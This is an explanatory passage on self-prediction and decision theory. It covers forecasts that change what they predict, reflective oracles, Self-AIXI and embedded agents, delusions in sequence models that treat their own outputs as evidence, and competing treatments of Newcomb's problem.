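These limits apply to general methods, and particular cases can be much easier. If a program carries out a million steps of arithmetic and then returns 10 whatever the result, we can tell what it will return without running it. The program that took the five-dollar note proved what it would do without simulating itself. Fink doubts that a human brain is normally the quickest predictor of its own decisions, but allows that it might be in exceptional cases.

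The limits also apply only to someone who has to do the whole calculation herself. Ruth's computer is a separate machine and may be much faster than her brain. It has to allow for her reading the output, but it can do this without simulating itself, by running the model of her brain twice, once with her reading "ten" and once with her reading "five". It can then print whichever forecast comes true in the model. If Ruth is set on defying it, neither forecast will come true, and a faster computer would only reach this result sooner.

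Ismael objects to Lloyd's argument on similar grounds. Even if a simulation took no computing effort, the person could look at the result and do something else, so computing limits are not needed to explain why she can make a forecast of her decision wrong. The objection is fair if the question is why people feel free, but computing limits still matter to an agent that doesn't want to defy its forecast and can't produce one before it has to act.

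### Whether freedom limits prediction

Askell distinguishes the claim that deliberation limits prediction from the view that deliberation crowds prediction out. The first claim rests on the case of Bob. Researchers have a machine that predicts what Bob will do with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see the prediction. They then ask it what he will do if they show him the prediction. Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true: that the machine's method always produces accurate predictions, that Bob's method always leads him to do something other than what he is told he will do, and that Bob can use the machine's output when he decides.

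In similar puzzles, people usually give up either the perfect predictor, as in the halting problem, or the agent's ability to succeed, as with the time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. Saying only that the machine and Bob can never meet is less satisfying, because there is often no independent reason to think so. Askell suggests that Bob might be unable to defy a prediction he has to make himself, if he can't help forming an accurate one between making up his mind and acting. This is much less plausible when the prediction comes from someone else. Askell concludes that the claim could be true but perhaps shouldn't worry us much, because the prediction affects what it predicts.

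The claim is true of predictions that Bob sees, but freedom has little to do with it. The box with two lights has no freedom and is just as hard to predict when it receives the prediction. A researcher who reads the machine's output over Bob's shoulder knows exactly what he will do, so it is misleading to say that he is unpredictable even to someone with full information.

Bob's case qualifies Joyce and Levi's shared view that an agent should never treat the likelihood of an action as a reason for performing it. Askell points out that if Bob enjoys acting against predictions, he commits no fallacy by taking his own expectations into account. When proving the computer wrong is worth $6 to Ruth, a forecast that she will take the ten makes taking the five worth $11 to her. She then has a good reason to take the five, but only because the forecast has changed what she would gain from taking it.

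### Reading a forecast without wanting to defy it

If Ruth cares only about money and knows that both notes are genuine, she takes the ten whichever forecast she reads. A forecast that she will take the ten is therefore correct, and it stays correct when her computer shows it to her. In this case, the paradox gives her no reason to avoid predicting her own choice. Other forecasts may still change what she does, and with some kinds of reaction, more than one forecast would come true if she read it.

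An agent can be willing to go along with a forecast without simply obeying it. Rummens and Cuypers describe a "fatalist mechanism" that always does what it hears it will do. If Ruth worked like this, a forecast that she would take the five would come true as reliably as a forecast that she would take the ten. Her computer could therefore cost her $5 every time and still have a perfect record.

Most people are somewhere between the fatalist and the rebel. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that we reject a forecast under certain conditions, such as when we learn that the forecaster is trying to manipulate us or that the predicted behaviour comes from an urge we don't want to act on. They call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and point out that a deterministic system can have it. Ruth had it when she rejected the forecast based on her half-asleep scans. She didn't want to prove the computer wrong,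 but she saw from the forecast that she would make a mistake, in time to avoid it. Someone who only wants to choose well will therefore tend to falsify forecasts of her own mistakes if she reads them in time and can do better, though a smoker who reads that she will relapse may be unable to prevent it.

Ismael argues that reacting to one's own predictions can even be an advantage. An all-knowing oracle that answers questions on a screen couldn't correctly say whether the answer about to appear is "no". But if we asked it what answer is about to appear, any answer it gave would be correct, so it could choose the one whose effects it preferred. Ismael thinks that deciding is like answering the second question. Whatever answer Ruth settles on to "What will I decide?" will be true, so she can decide first and then use her decision to predict what she will do. How confident she should be in that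 prediction depends on how reliably she carries out decisions of that kind. She can be almost certain that she will raise her hand in a second, but less certain how much she will exercise this month.

This is close to Joyce's view that decisions are self-fulfilling beliefs, and it explains why an agent often doesn't need a mechanistic forecast of its own choice. Ruth still has to compare what the notes are worth, because "I will decide to take the five" would be just as true as "I will decide to take the ten" if she settled on it.

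## Predicting agents that are themselves predicting

A forecast that Ruth will take the ten remains true after she reads it if she cares only about money, but not if she is determined to prove her computer wrong. In the 1950s, economists studied this problem on a larger scale, in published forecasts of prices and elections that can change the results they predict. They found that at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published, as long as people's reactions don't jump suddenly when the forecast changes slightly. Researchers have since used similar mathematics to describe artificial agents that predict one another, and themselves, without contradiction.

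### A poll that changes the vote

Suppose a pollster publishes the share of the vote that she expects a candidate to win, and some of the candidate's supporters stay at home if they think he is doing well. If she publishes a forecast f, he wins a share of 0.6 − 0.3f. A forecast of 0.6 gives him only 0.42. If she publishes 0.42 instead, he gets about 0.47. The forecast that confirms itself has to satisfy

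f = 0.6 − 0.3f, so f = 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that there is a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it, provided their reaction is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. For a single vote share, the argument is the same as Arntzenius's proof for the balance between two options. The actual share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so if it changes without jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point from 0 to 1.

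To find this forecast, the pollster has to know how voters will react. If she thinks the 0.3 in the formula is 0.1, she will publish about 0.55, and the candidate will get about 0.44.

There may also be several self-confirming forecasts. Suppose voters like to back a winner. The candidate gets 0.3 of the vote if the forecast is 0.4 or less and 0.7 if it is 0.6 or more, and his share rises linearly between those points. A forecast of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 would then come true. A pollster who cares only about being right has no reason to prefer one of these to the others, although her choice could decide who wins.

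### Reactions that jump

Now suppose that the candidate gets 0.55 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.45 if it is 0.5 or more. No forecast comes true, just as no prediction entered into the box with two lights did. But suppose that if the forecast is exactly 0.5, each supporter who might stay at home tosses a coin to decide whether to vote. About half of them vote, and the candidate gets about 0.5, as forecast.

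The same change would make Bob predictable. If he were told that he was exactly 50 per cent likely to do something, and tossed a coin to decide whether to do it, the forecast would be right. But someone who only wants to falsify forecasts has no reason to toss the coin.

Players of rock-paper-scissors do have a reason to randomise. A player who foresees rock plays paper, but a player who foresees paper plays scissors, and so on. No pair of definite moves lets both players predict correctly and also reply as well as possible. But if each expects the other to play each move with a probability of one third, all three moves are equally good. Both can then play each move a third of the time, which makes both forecasts correct. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. The man in Damascus reached a similar balance when both cities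 looked equally good to him. As in his case, the forecast gives only probabilities, so neither player knows which move is coming.

### Programs that consult the same oracle

A program that tries to predict its opponent may also have to predict the opponent's prediction of it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with matching pennies. Two programs, each with the other's source code, choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each program runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither run ends. If each could foresee the other's choice, there would be a contradiction, because the loser would have chosen differently.

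In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. An oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs is not enough here, because it can't in general predict programs that consult an oracle themselves. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Each question names a program M and a probability p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

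- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The rules cover programs that may toss coins but are certain to stop and return 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that follows the rules for every such program.

Suppose that M is designed to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, M would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time and x would be 1. If x were above 0.5, M would return 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer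 no every time and x would be 0. The only consistent value is x = 0.5, where M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5 and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

The oracle's answers are independent, even when the question is the same. If Ruth asks about M just before M asks about itself, she and M will get the same answer only half the time. She can find out that M is equally likely to return 0 and 1, but not which it will return. So the oracle avoids the paradox of predictability by never giving a definite forecast of what M will do.

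An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with expected utilities u₁ and u₀, both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, which is true only when u₁ is greater than u₀. If the ten is worth 1 and the five is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.75, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the ten.

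When several such agents play a game, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. If a game has several equilibria, each corresponds to some reflective oracle. The players reach the same equilibrium because they all consult the same oracle.

This agent takes the ten where program A took the five, but its design doesn't solve the problem of spurious counterfactuals. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a correct program that computes what would follow from each action, including those it won't take. Program A went wrong because it had to derive these consequences by proving facts about its own behaviour.

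### The grain of truth

The players in those games have each other's code, but people usually have to learn what others will do by watching them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game can learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The players have to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, act as well as possible given those beliefs, and give positive initial probability to the strategies the others really use, which is called the "grain of truth" condition.

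The condition is hard to meet. Suppose Anna has a list of strategies that Ben might use, and works out her own best strategy from it. Ben can learn to predict her only if that strategy is on his list of strategies she might use. If he adds it, his beliefs about her change. His own best strategy may then change too, and if it does, Anna has to add the new one to her list. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe this loop and conclude that the players need another kind of fixed point, in which their lists already contain the best strategies for players who use those lists.

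A small list of strategies can work for a particular game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats, and every strategy on the list cooperates until some round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If Anna is almost sure that Ben will first defect in round 10, she may do best to start defecting in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. But the list leaves out nearly everything else Ben might do. There are too many possible strategies to list them all and give each a positive probability. Listing all computable strategies doesn't work either, because the best reply to such broad beliefs is generally not computable.

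*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle. Its list contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including all computable strategies. It also contains a best strategy for any reasonable set of beliefs about the list, because a program can find one by consulting the oracle.

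They prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. For players who don't know the game, they prove a similar result using Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs, follows the best strategy for it for a while, and then picks again. The extra exploration matters because an ordinary Bayesian player may never try an action that she wrongly thinks is dangerous.

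Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that players in games like matching pennies won't learn to predict each other if small random amounts are added to their payoffs. A rational player randomises only when her options are exactly equal in value, and random disturbances make exact ties almost impossible. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set-up doesn't allow arbitrary disturbances, and that the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to produce exact ties. This answers the objection, but it makes the result depend heavily on all the players using one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that uses the same oracle to reason about itself and its surroundings.

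### An agent with a model of its own future choices

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Roughly speaking, it considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. If the shortest description of an environment is K bits long, its starting weight is 2^(−K), so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. AIXI updates these weights as it makes observations, and plans its actions to get the highest expected reward. It treats its actions as coming from outside the environment, like those of a person playing a video game. No program could carry out AIXI's calculations, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI.

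Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced a variant called Self-AIXI in 2023. It has beliefs about its environment and also about its own policy, which is the rule that determines how it acts after each possible history. It averages each set of hypotheses into a predictive model. One model, ξ, predicts what it will observe, and the other, ζ, predicts what it will do. After a history h, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

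Q(h, a) = expected future reward if it does a now and then acts as ζ predicts, in the environment that ξ predicts.

Self-AIXI therefore chooses its present action by comparing the options, but predicts its later actions. X needed to do the same in the game from Rabinowicz, where he could stop and get 9, or go on and later choose between 0 and 10. Suppose he is certain to move again. If ζ assigns a probability of 0.95 to his picking the 10, going on has an expected value of 9.5, so he goes on. When he reaches the later choice, he compares 0 with 10 and takes the 10, whatever ζ predicted. Even Levi and Spohn could accept this use of self-prediction, because it concerns a later choice.

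But if ζ gives a probability of only 0.5 to his picking the 10, going on has an expected value of 5, so he stops. He would have picked the 10, but because he stops, he gets no chance to correct his pessimistic view of himself.

Catt and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among its hypotheses about itself, but they did not construct a set of hypotheses for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle. If ζ and ξ cover every policy and environment that a program can generate with the oracle's help, a Self-AIXI policy based on them is also one of those policies. Catt and colleagues' argument also depends on a condition called being "reasonable off-policy", where "off-policy" means in situations that the agent's own policy would not lead to. Wyeth and colleagues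 call this condition technical and slightly unnatural, and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any choice of hypotheses. So they have shown that Self-AIXI can have consistent beliefs about itself, but not that it will choose well.

### The prize and the frog

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. An embedded agent might instead use a single model to predict both its actions and its observations. Language models already do something like this in conversation, since their own words and the user's are parts of one sequence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how delusions can arise in such a model.

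In one example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model correctly learns that when the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. It then has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to the sequence as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being there. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. Half the time it will find the frog, an outcome to which it had assigned probability 0.

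Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. Even after the customer says the menu is tacos, the assistant soon goes back to cheeseburgers.

The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, by removing the arrows from causes to the action as causal decision theorists do. Picking box 1 is then not evidence about where the prize is, so the model assigns a probability of one half to finding it there. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. To apply the remedy, we have to know what causes what. If the choice of box affected where the prize ended up, it would be correct to infer the prize's location from the choice. The problem also disappears if the model can see where the prize is before it chooses, because its choice adds no information.

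An action is evidence about the world only if the process that produced it was sensitive to the relevant facts. The expert's process was sensitive to them, and Ruth's may have been when her computer forecast that she would take the five. The model's process was not sensitive to them, because it chose at random.

### Where the plain extension of AIXI fails

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. Their "joint AIXI" uses one universal model for the whole sequence of actions and observations. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the sequence and sees what the model predicts next. Because the model covers actions too, hypotheses that predicted the agent's earlier actions well gain weight, and this affects what the agent expects to observe.

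They test this model in a simple environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its reward always equals its output. A person would soon notice the pattern. But for some sequences of actions, the model never reliably assigns high probability to the next reward matching the action. The total probability it assigns to the observed rewards falls towards 0. With AIXI's usual model, that probability always stays above a fixed positive number, because the model includes an environment that copies the action as the reward.

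This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof uses the worst possible sequence of actions, which no program could produce. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would do badly in practice. The failure also depends on the model reserving some probability for the sequence ending, since programs sometimes stop producing output. If we rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, the model learns to predict any deterministic environment that a program can generate, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that something similar holds for environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

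Joint AIXI also lacks a grain of truth about itself, because its own behaviour is too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single model, but give the agent hypotheses that can include its own behaviour. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe gives a probability to every possible history of actions and observations, so it describes both how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. The agent averages its hypotheses into a mixture ρ, which has two parts:

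- The self-model ρ(a | h) gives the probability that the agent does a after history h.
- The environment model ρ(e | h, a) gives the probability that it then observes e.

The agent updates its beliefs after each of its own actions and each observation. To choose a policy, it replaces its self-model with a candidate policy, keeps the environment model, and calculates the expected reward under that policy. It does this for every candidate and follows the one with the highest expected reward. The agent therefore sets aside its prediction of what it will do while it compares its options, as Ruth does when she asks what the five would be worth.

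One of the method's two assumptions, the "grain of uncertainty", is that ρ gives a positive probability to every history and to every action that might follow it. This avoids the 0/0 that arises when an agent conditions on an action it is certain it won't take. The assumption holds if ρ includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

The agent also needs a grain of truth, meaning that for some constant C > 0, ρ gives every history at least C times its true probability. The true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its starting beliefs and how it plans. If its designers change either, they may also change the universe the agent has to learn about.

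Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of the whole future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, so it learns to predict its own actions as well as its surroundings. They also prove that a "reflective universal inductor" exists, a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use that same predictor. It is an alternative to reflective oracles for obtaining a grain of truth.

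The theorem concerns histories that occur, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent is right about actions it never takes. An agent could predict its own behaviour correctly and still undervalue the ten, like the agent that expected to take the ten only if it had been damaged by a cosmic ray. Neither assumption rules this out. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that the agents approach equilibria that don't depend on such mistaken beliefs.

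### When an action really is evidence

These agents deliberately treat their own actions as evidence, the same practice that deluded the model with the two boxes. Meulemans and colleagues defend this by pointing out that agents can resemble one another, for example as copies of the same AI system.

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with another agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent gives a probability of 0.4 to both cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the other two outcomes. Given that it cooperates, the probability that the other does too is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Given that it defects, this falls to 0.2. So the two actions are worth:

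- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

The agent therefore cooperates. If it thought the two choices were independent, cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove, under a mild technical assumption, that an embedded agent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian one if its starting beliefs about its own policy are independent of its starting beliefs about its environment.

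Whether such an agent is deluded depends on whether the connection it believes in is real. The two-box model left out the possibility that the chooser doesn't know where the prize is. Suppose we add this hypothesis, give it half the weight, and let the agent play repeatedly. At first, the agent expects the prize with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is too high. The first time it finds a frog, it learns that it doesn't choose like the expert, and from then on it expects the prize half the time. An agent that plays against real copies of itself would instead find that their choices keep matching its own. A causal decision theorist would still object to its cooperating, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's.

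### Is accurate self-prediction the same as deciding?

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post, argues that prediction and decision coincide in the limit. An agent that models itself well enough is modelling its own deliberation, so it makes the decision by finishing the model. Conversely, an agent that has decided, and doesn't suffer from weakness of will, has correctly predicted its next action. The post adds that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. Someone who thinks she can improve may work harder and improve, while someone who doubts it may not. If several such beliefs are available, the agent should choose the most useful one.

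This is partly true, because if Ruth modelled all of her own reasoning about the notes, she would have done that reasoning. But if she only reads the forecast off a screen, she still has to decide. A forecast can also be accurate when the choice it predicts is a bad one, as with program A.

The post also concludes that weakness of will "should not exist" in someone who can predict herself well enough. Commenters disagreed. One compared a person to two agents sharing a skull, one that makes plans and another that prefers to lie in bed. This objection seems right, because predicting what the pair will do doesn't stop them from doing it.

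Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs is also harder for an agent that relies on proofs. Suppose it could prove both "if I can prove that I will take the five, I will take it" and the same statement about the ten. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that it will take the five and that it will take the ten. If it can take only one, its proof system is inconsistent. The pollster didn't have this problem when choosing between several self-confirming forecasts, because each was true only if she published it.

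### What unlimited computing power assumes away

AIXI and its variants can do calculations that no physical computer could finish. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce guesses that converge on the probabilities of the oracle's answers. But the program can't in general tell how close its current guess is, so an agent with a deadline would not know whether to trust its latest guess.

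The oracle also removes the timing problem that stopped a program from simulating its entire run before acting. An agent can ask the oracle about a program that includes the agent's own calculations and get an answer in a single step. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computing power as a serious limitation of the oracle-based version of AIXI, partly because it leaves unclear how the agent would approach improving itself.

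These results show that an agent can, in principle, have correct beliefs about its own behaviour and still choose what is best by its own standards, but they do not show that an agent with limited time can do both.

Even the ideal agents may need a long time to learn. If an agent gives the true universe a starting weight of 2^(−100), its total expected prediction error over its whole life is at most 100 bits, in a standard measure. That is small for an endless life, but the errors could come in the few decisions that matter most. The bound also grows with the complexity of the true universe, and a universe that contains the agent may be very complex.

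Meulemans and colleagues think their theory applies to current AI systems that predict actions and observations together. These systems have no oracle, and the theorems do not prove that they have a grain of truth about themselves. A system that has learned mainly from records of people's actions may also predict its own behaviour badly, because those people often knew things it does not.

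## Choosing when the choice has already been predicted (Newcomb's problem)

A forecaster can seal a forecast in an envelope so that the person choosing can't read it and defy it. But the forecaster may already have acted on the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the forecaster has used it to decide how much money to leave her.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Suppose Ruth sees two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor examined her and predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. Ruth knows all this and knows that the predictor is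 usually right, but she doesn't know what it predicted.

| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly on what it was. Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box. Gregory Benford, who worked with him, recalls Newcomb asking why anyone would fight a God-like being.

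### What each theory recommends

Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose it is the same whichever choice Ruth makes. For an evidential decision theorist, the two choices are then worth:

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

| Accuracy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
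| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. The threshold is this low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. If the transparent box held $100,000, the threshold would be 55 per cent.

A causal decision theorist treats the contents of the opaque box as settled. If Ruth's credence that it is full is p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, however accurate the predictor is.

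In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes some conditions these figures depend on. One is that the predictor must be accurate both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Suppose 95 per cent of people take both boxes and the predictor forecasts "both" for everyone. It is right 95 per cent of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both.

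The predictor's accuracy must also hold for Ruth given everything else she knows. In a story Neal discusses, a philosophy student appears on a game show where the predictor has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. Her classmates think taking both boxes is obviously right. From these two facts, she can infer that her opaque box is empty. On both theories, she should then take both boxes, despite the predictor's excellent record with other contestants.

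### A machine to design and a choice to make

*Should VS Would and Newcomb's Paradox* applies dadadarren's ban on mixing deliberation with mechanistic analysis to this problem. The predictor treats Ruth as a machine and works out what she will do, but the question put to her assumes that she is free to choose either option. dadadarren thinks the question should have been how to design a machine for this situation. The uncontroversial answer to that question is to build one that takes one box, so that the predictor leaves a million for it to collect. On dadadarren's view, it makes no sense for someone in front of the boxes to ask what she should do when what she would do is "part of the problem".

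However, Ruth doesn't have to reason from a forecast of her own choice, because she doesn't know what the forecast was. She can suppose that she takes one box, and then that she takes both, without contradicting anything she believes. She knows only that someone else has analysed her and is usually right. She can use this fact about her surroundings in deciding, just as she used her computer's surprising forecast as evidence that the ten was forged.

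The charge of mixing is even harder to defend when the predictor is poor. In the comments, dadadarren imagines predicting someone's choice with 51 per cent accuracy, giving her the envelope to put in her pocket, and then placing $1,000 on the table. dadadarren asks whether she would be richer if she refused the $1,000 and, if not, how accurate the predictor would have to be before she should refuse it. dadadarren sees no good reason to set a cut-off at any level of accuracy.

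A commenter replied that it depends on where the accuracy comes from. Suppose the reader can read only 2 per cent of people, but is right about them 90 per cent of the time. If someone who doesn't know whether she is one of them takes the $1,000, she has a 98 per cent chance of being $1,000 better off and a 2 per cent chance of being, on average, about $800,000 worse off. Overall, taking it leaves her about $15,000 worse off on average. The commenter would refuse the $1,000 even if the reader were only 51 per cent accurate, as long as he knew that this figure applied to him.

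dadadarren gets a cut-off of 50.05 per cent from this evidential calculation. A causal decision theorist needs no cut-off, since she always takes the money. So the two theories disagree even when the forecast leaves Ruth's choice almost completely open, and it is hard to see how such a weak forecast could make the question inconsistent.

### Two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) also argue that the problem runs two things together, but they mean two games rather than two perspectives. A player they call Fearful takes one box, and a player they call Realist takes both. Let y be the player's choice and g the predictor's forecast. The players build up the probabilities of the four possible outcomes in different ways:

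- Fearful: P(y and g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
- Realist: P(y and g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

In Fearful's game, the predictor sets its accuracy, P(g | y), the probability of forecast g given choice y. The player sets P(y), the probability of each choice. If the predictor is accurate, the player should take one box with probability 1. In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(g), the probability of each forecast, and the player sets P(y | g). Since she doesn't know the forecast, her choice probabilities must be the same for every forecast. She should take both boxes with probability 1.

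The two games conflict. Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and, out of 1,000 players, half take each option:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 450 | 50 |
| Takes both | 50 | 450 |

When the predictor forecasts that a player will take both boxes, 90 per cent of players do so, compared with 10 per cent when it forecasts that they will take one. Their choices therefore depend statistically on the forecast, which Realist's game does not allow. Wolpert and Benford prove that for any accuracy above one half, the choice can be independent of the forecast only if the player is certain to take one box or certain to take both. They conclude that each game has a single correct answer and that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until we know which game Ruth is playing. They repeat the argument in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013).

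They add that the order of events makes no difference. If the predictor made its "prediction" after the choice, Fearful would worry that it could see what she had done, and Realist would be assuming that she could hide her choice completely.

Put this way, Realist's assumption looks bad, but a causal decision theorist doesn't need it. Neal objects that a game in which forecast and choice are independent leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. The forecast can be statistically related to the choice even if neither causes the other. For example, both may result from the state of Ruth's brain when the predictor examined it. A model with only two variables can't represent this common cause.

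A causal decision theorist can therefore accept every number in the table. She adds only that the 450 players who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty would have left with nothing if they had taken only that box, and that the 450 who won a million could have had $1,000 more by taking both. An evidential decision theorist doesn't think these claims should guide the choice. They disagree about what would have happened and whether it matters, and the table doesn't settle either question.

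### An illusion of choice

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that there is no right choice, because the problem is a disguised paradox of self-reference. He represents the chooser as trying to do the opposite of what a demon predicts, while the demon predicts whatever she chooses. Combined, these mean that she chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses. This resembles the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). On his account, the chooser is playing against herself, and the demon hides this by reflecting her own choice back to her.

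Slezak draws support from Richard Jeffrey, who had earlier used ratifiability to defend evidential decision theory in such cases. By 2004 Jeffrey no longer thought Newcomb's problem was a genuine decision problem, and he compared it to Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs continuously and ends where it began.

But Slezak's formula describes the box with two lights better than it describes Ruth, who wants money and has no wish to defy the predictor for its own sake. If she would take both boxes whatever the forecast was, a forecast of "both" is correct and there is no paradox. The same is true of "one" if she would always take one. She would most like to take both boxes when the predictor expects her to take one. This is unlikely with an accurate predictor, but it is not contradictory. Slezak's demon is also right only 95 per cent of the time, so someone who did the opposite of what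 it expected would be one of its mistakes.

Slezak suggests simulating the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, so a computer could fill the box in that interval. Neal calls such a short interval ridiculous because the chooser needs time to think, and perhaps to change her mind, after the predictor has filled the box.

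Even if Jeffrey is right about what to call the problem, Ruth still seems to be making a decision. She has two boxes in front of her, she can pick up one or both, and she will leave with more or less money as a result.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the question as posed but change what the agent is choosing. They treat an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results, rather than which physical act would.

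They compare Ruth and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate model of Ruth's reasoning will return the same answer she does, so when she imagines her decision procedure returning "one box", she should imagine the predictor's model returning it too. At 99 per cent accuracy, taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same figures, but for a different reason.

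We can see the difference in a case where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory, in its simple form, recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, as causal decision theory does, because the lesion does not copy or model her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal decision theorist would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor examined her, but would see no point in committing not to smoke. This suggests that the two cases are different.

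It also means that the accuracy figure alone doesn't determine what a functional decision theorist should do. Suppose one predictor is 90 per cent accurate because it runs a rough model of Ruth's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the connection between forecast and choice but doesn't remove it, so she should take one box. Another predictor is equally accurate but only asks people what they studied. Its forecast is related to her choice much as the lesion is to smoking, so by the theory's own reasoning she should apparently take both boxes. If Ruth were an evidential decision theorist, she would take one box in each case, as long as she couldn't guess the forecast from her own subject.

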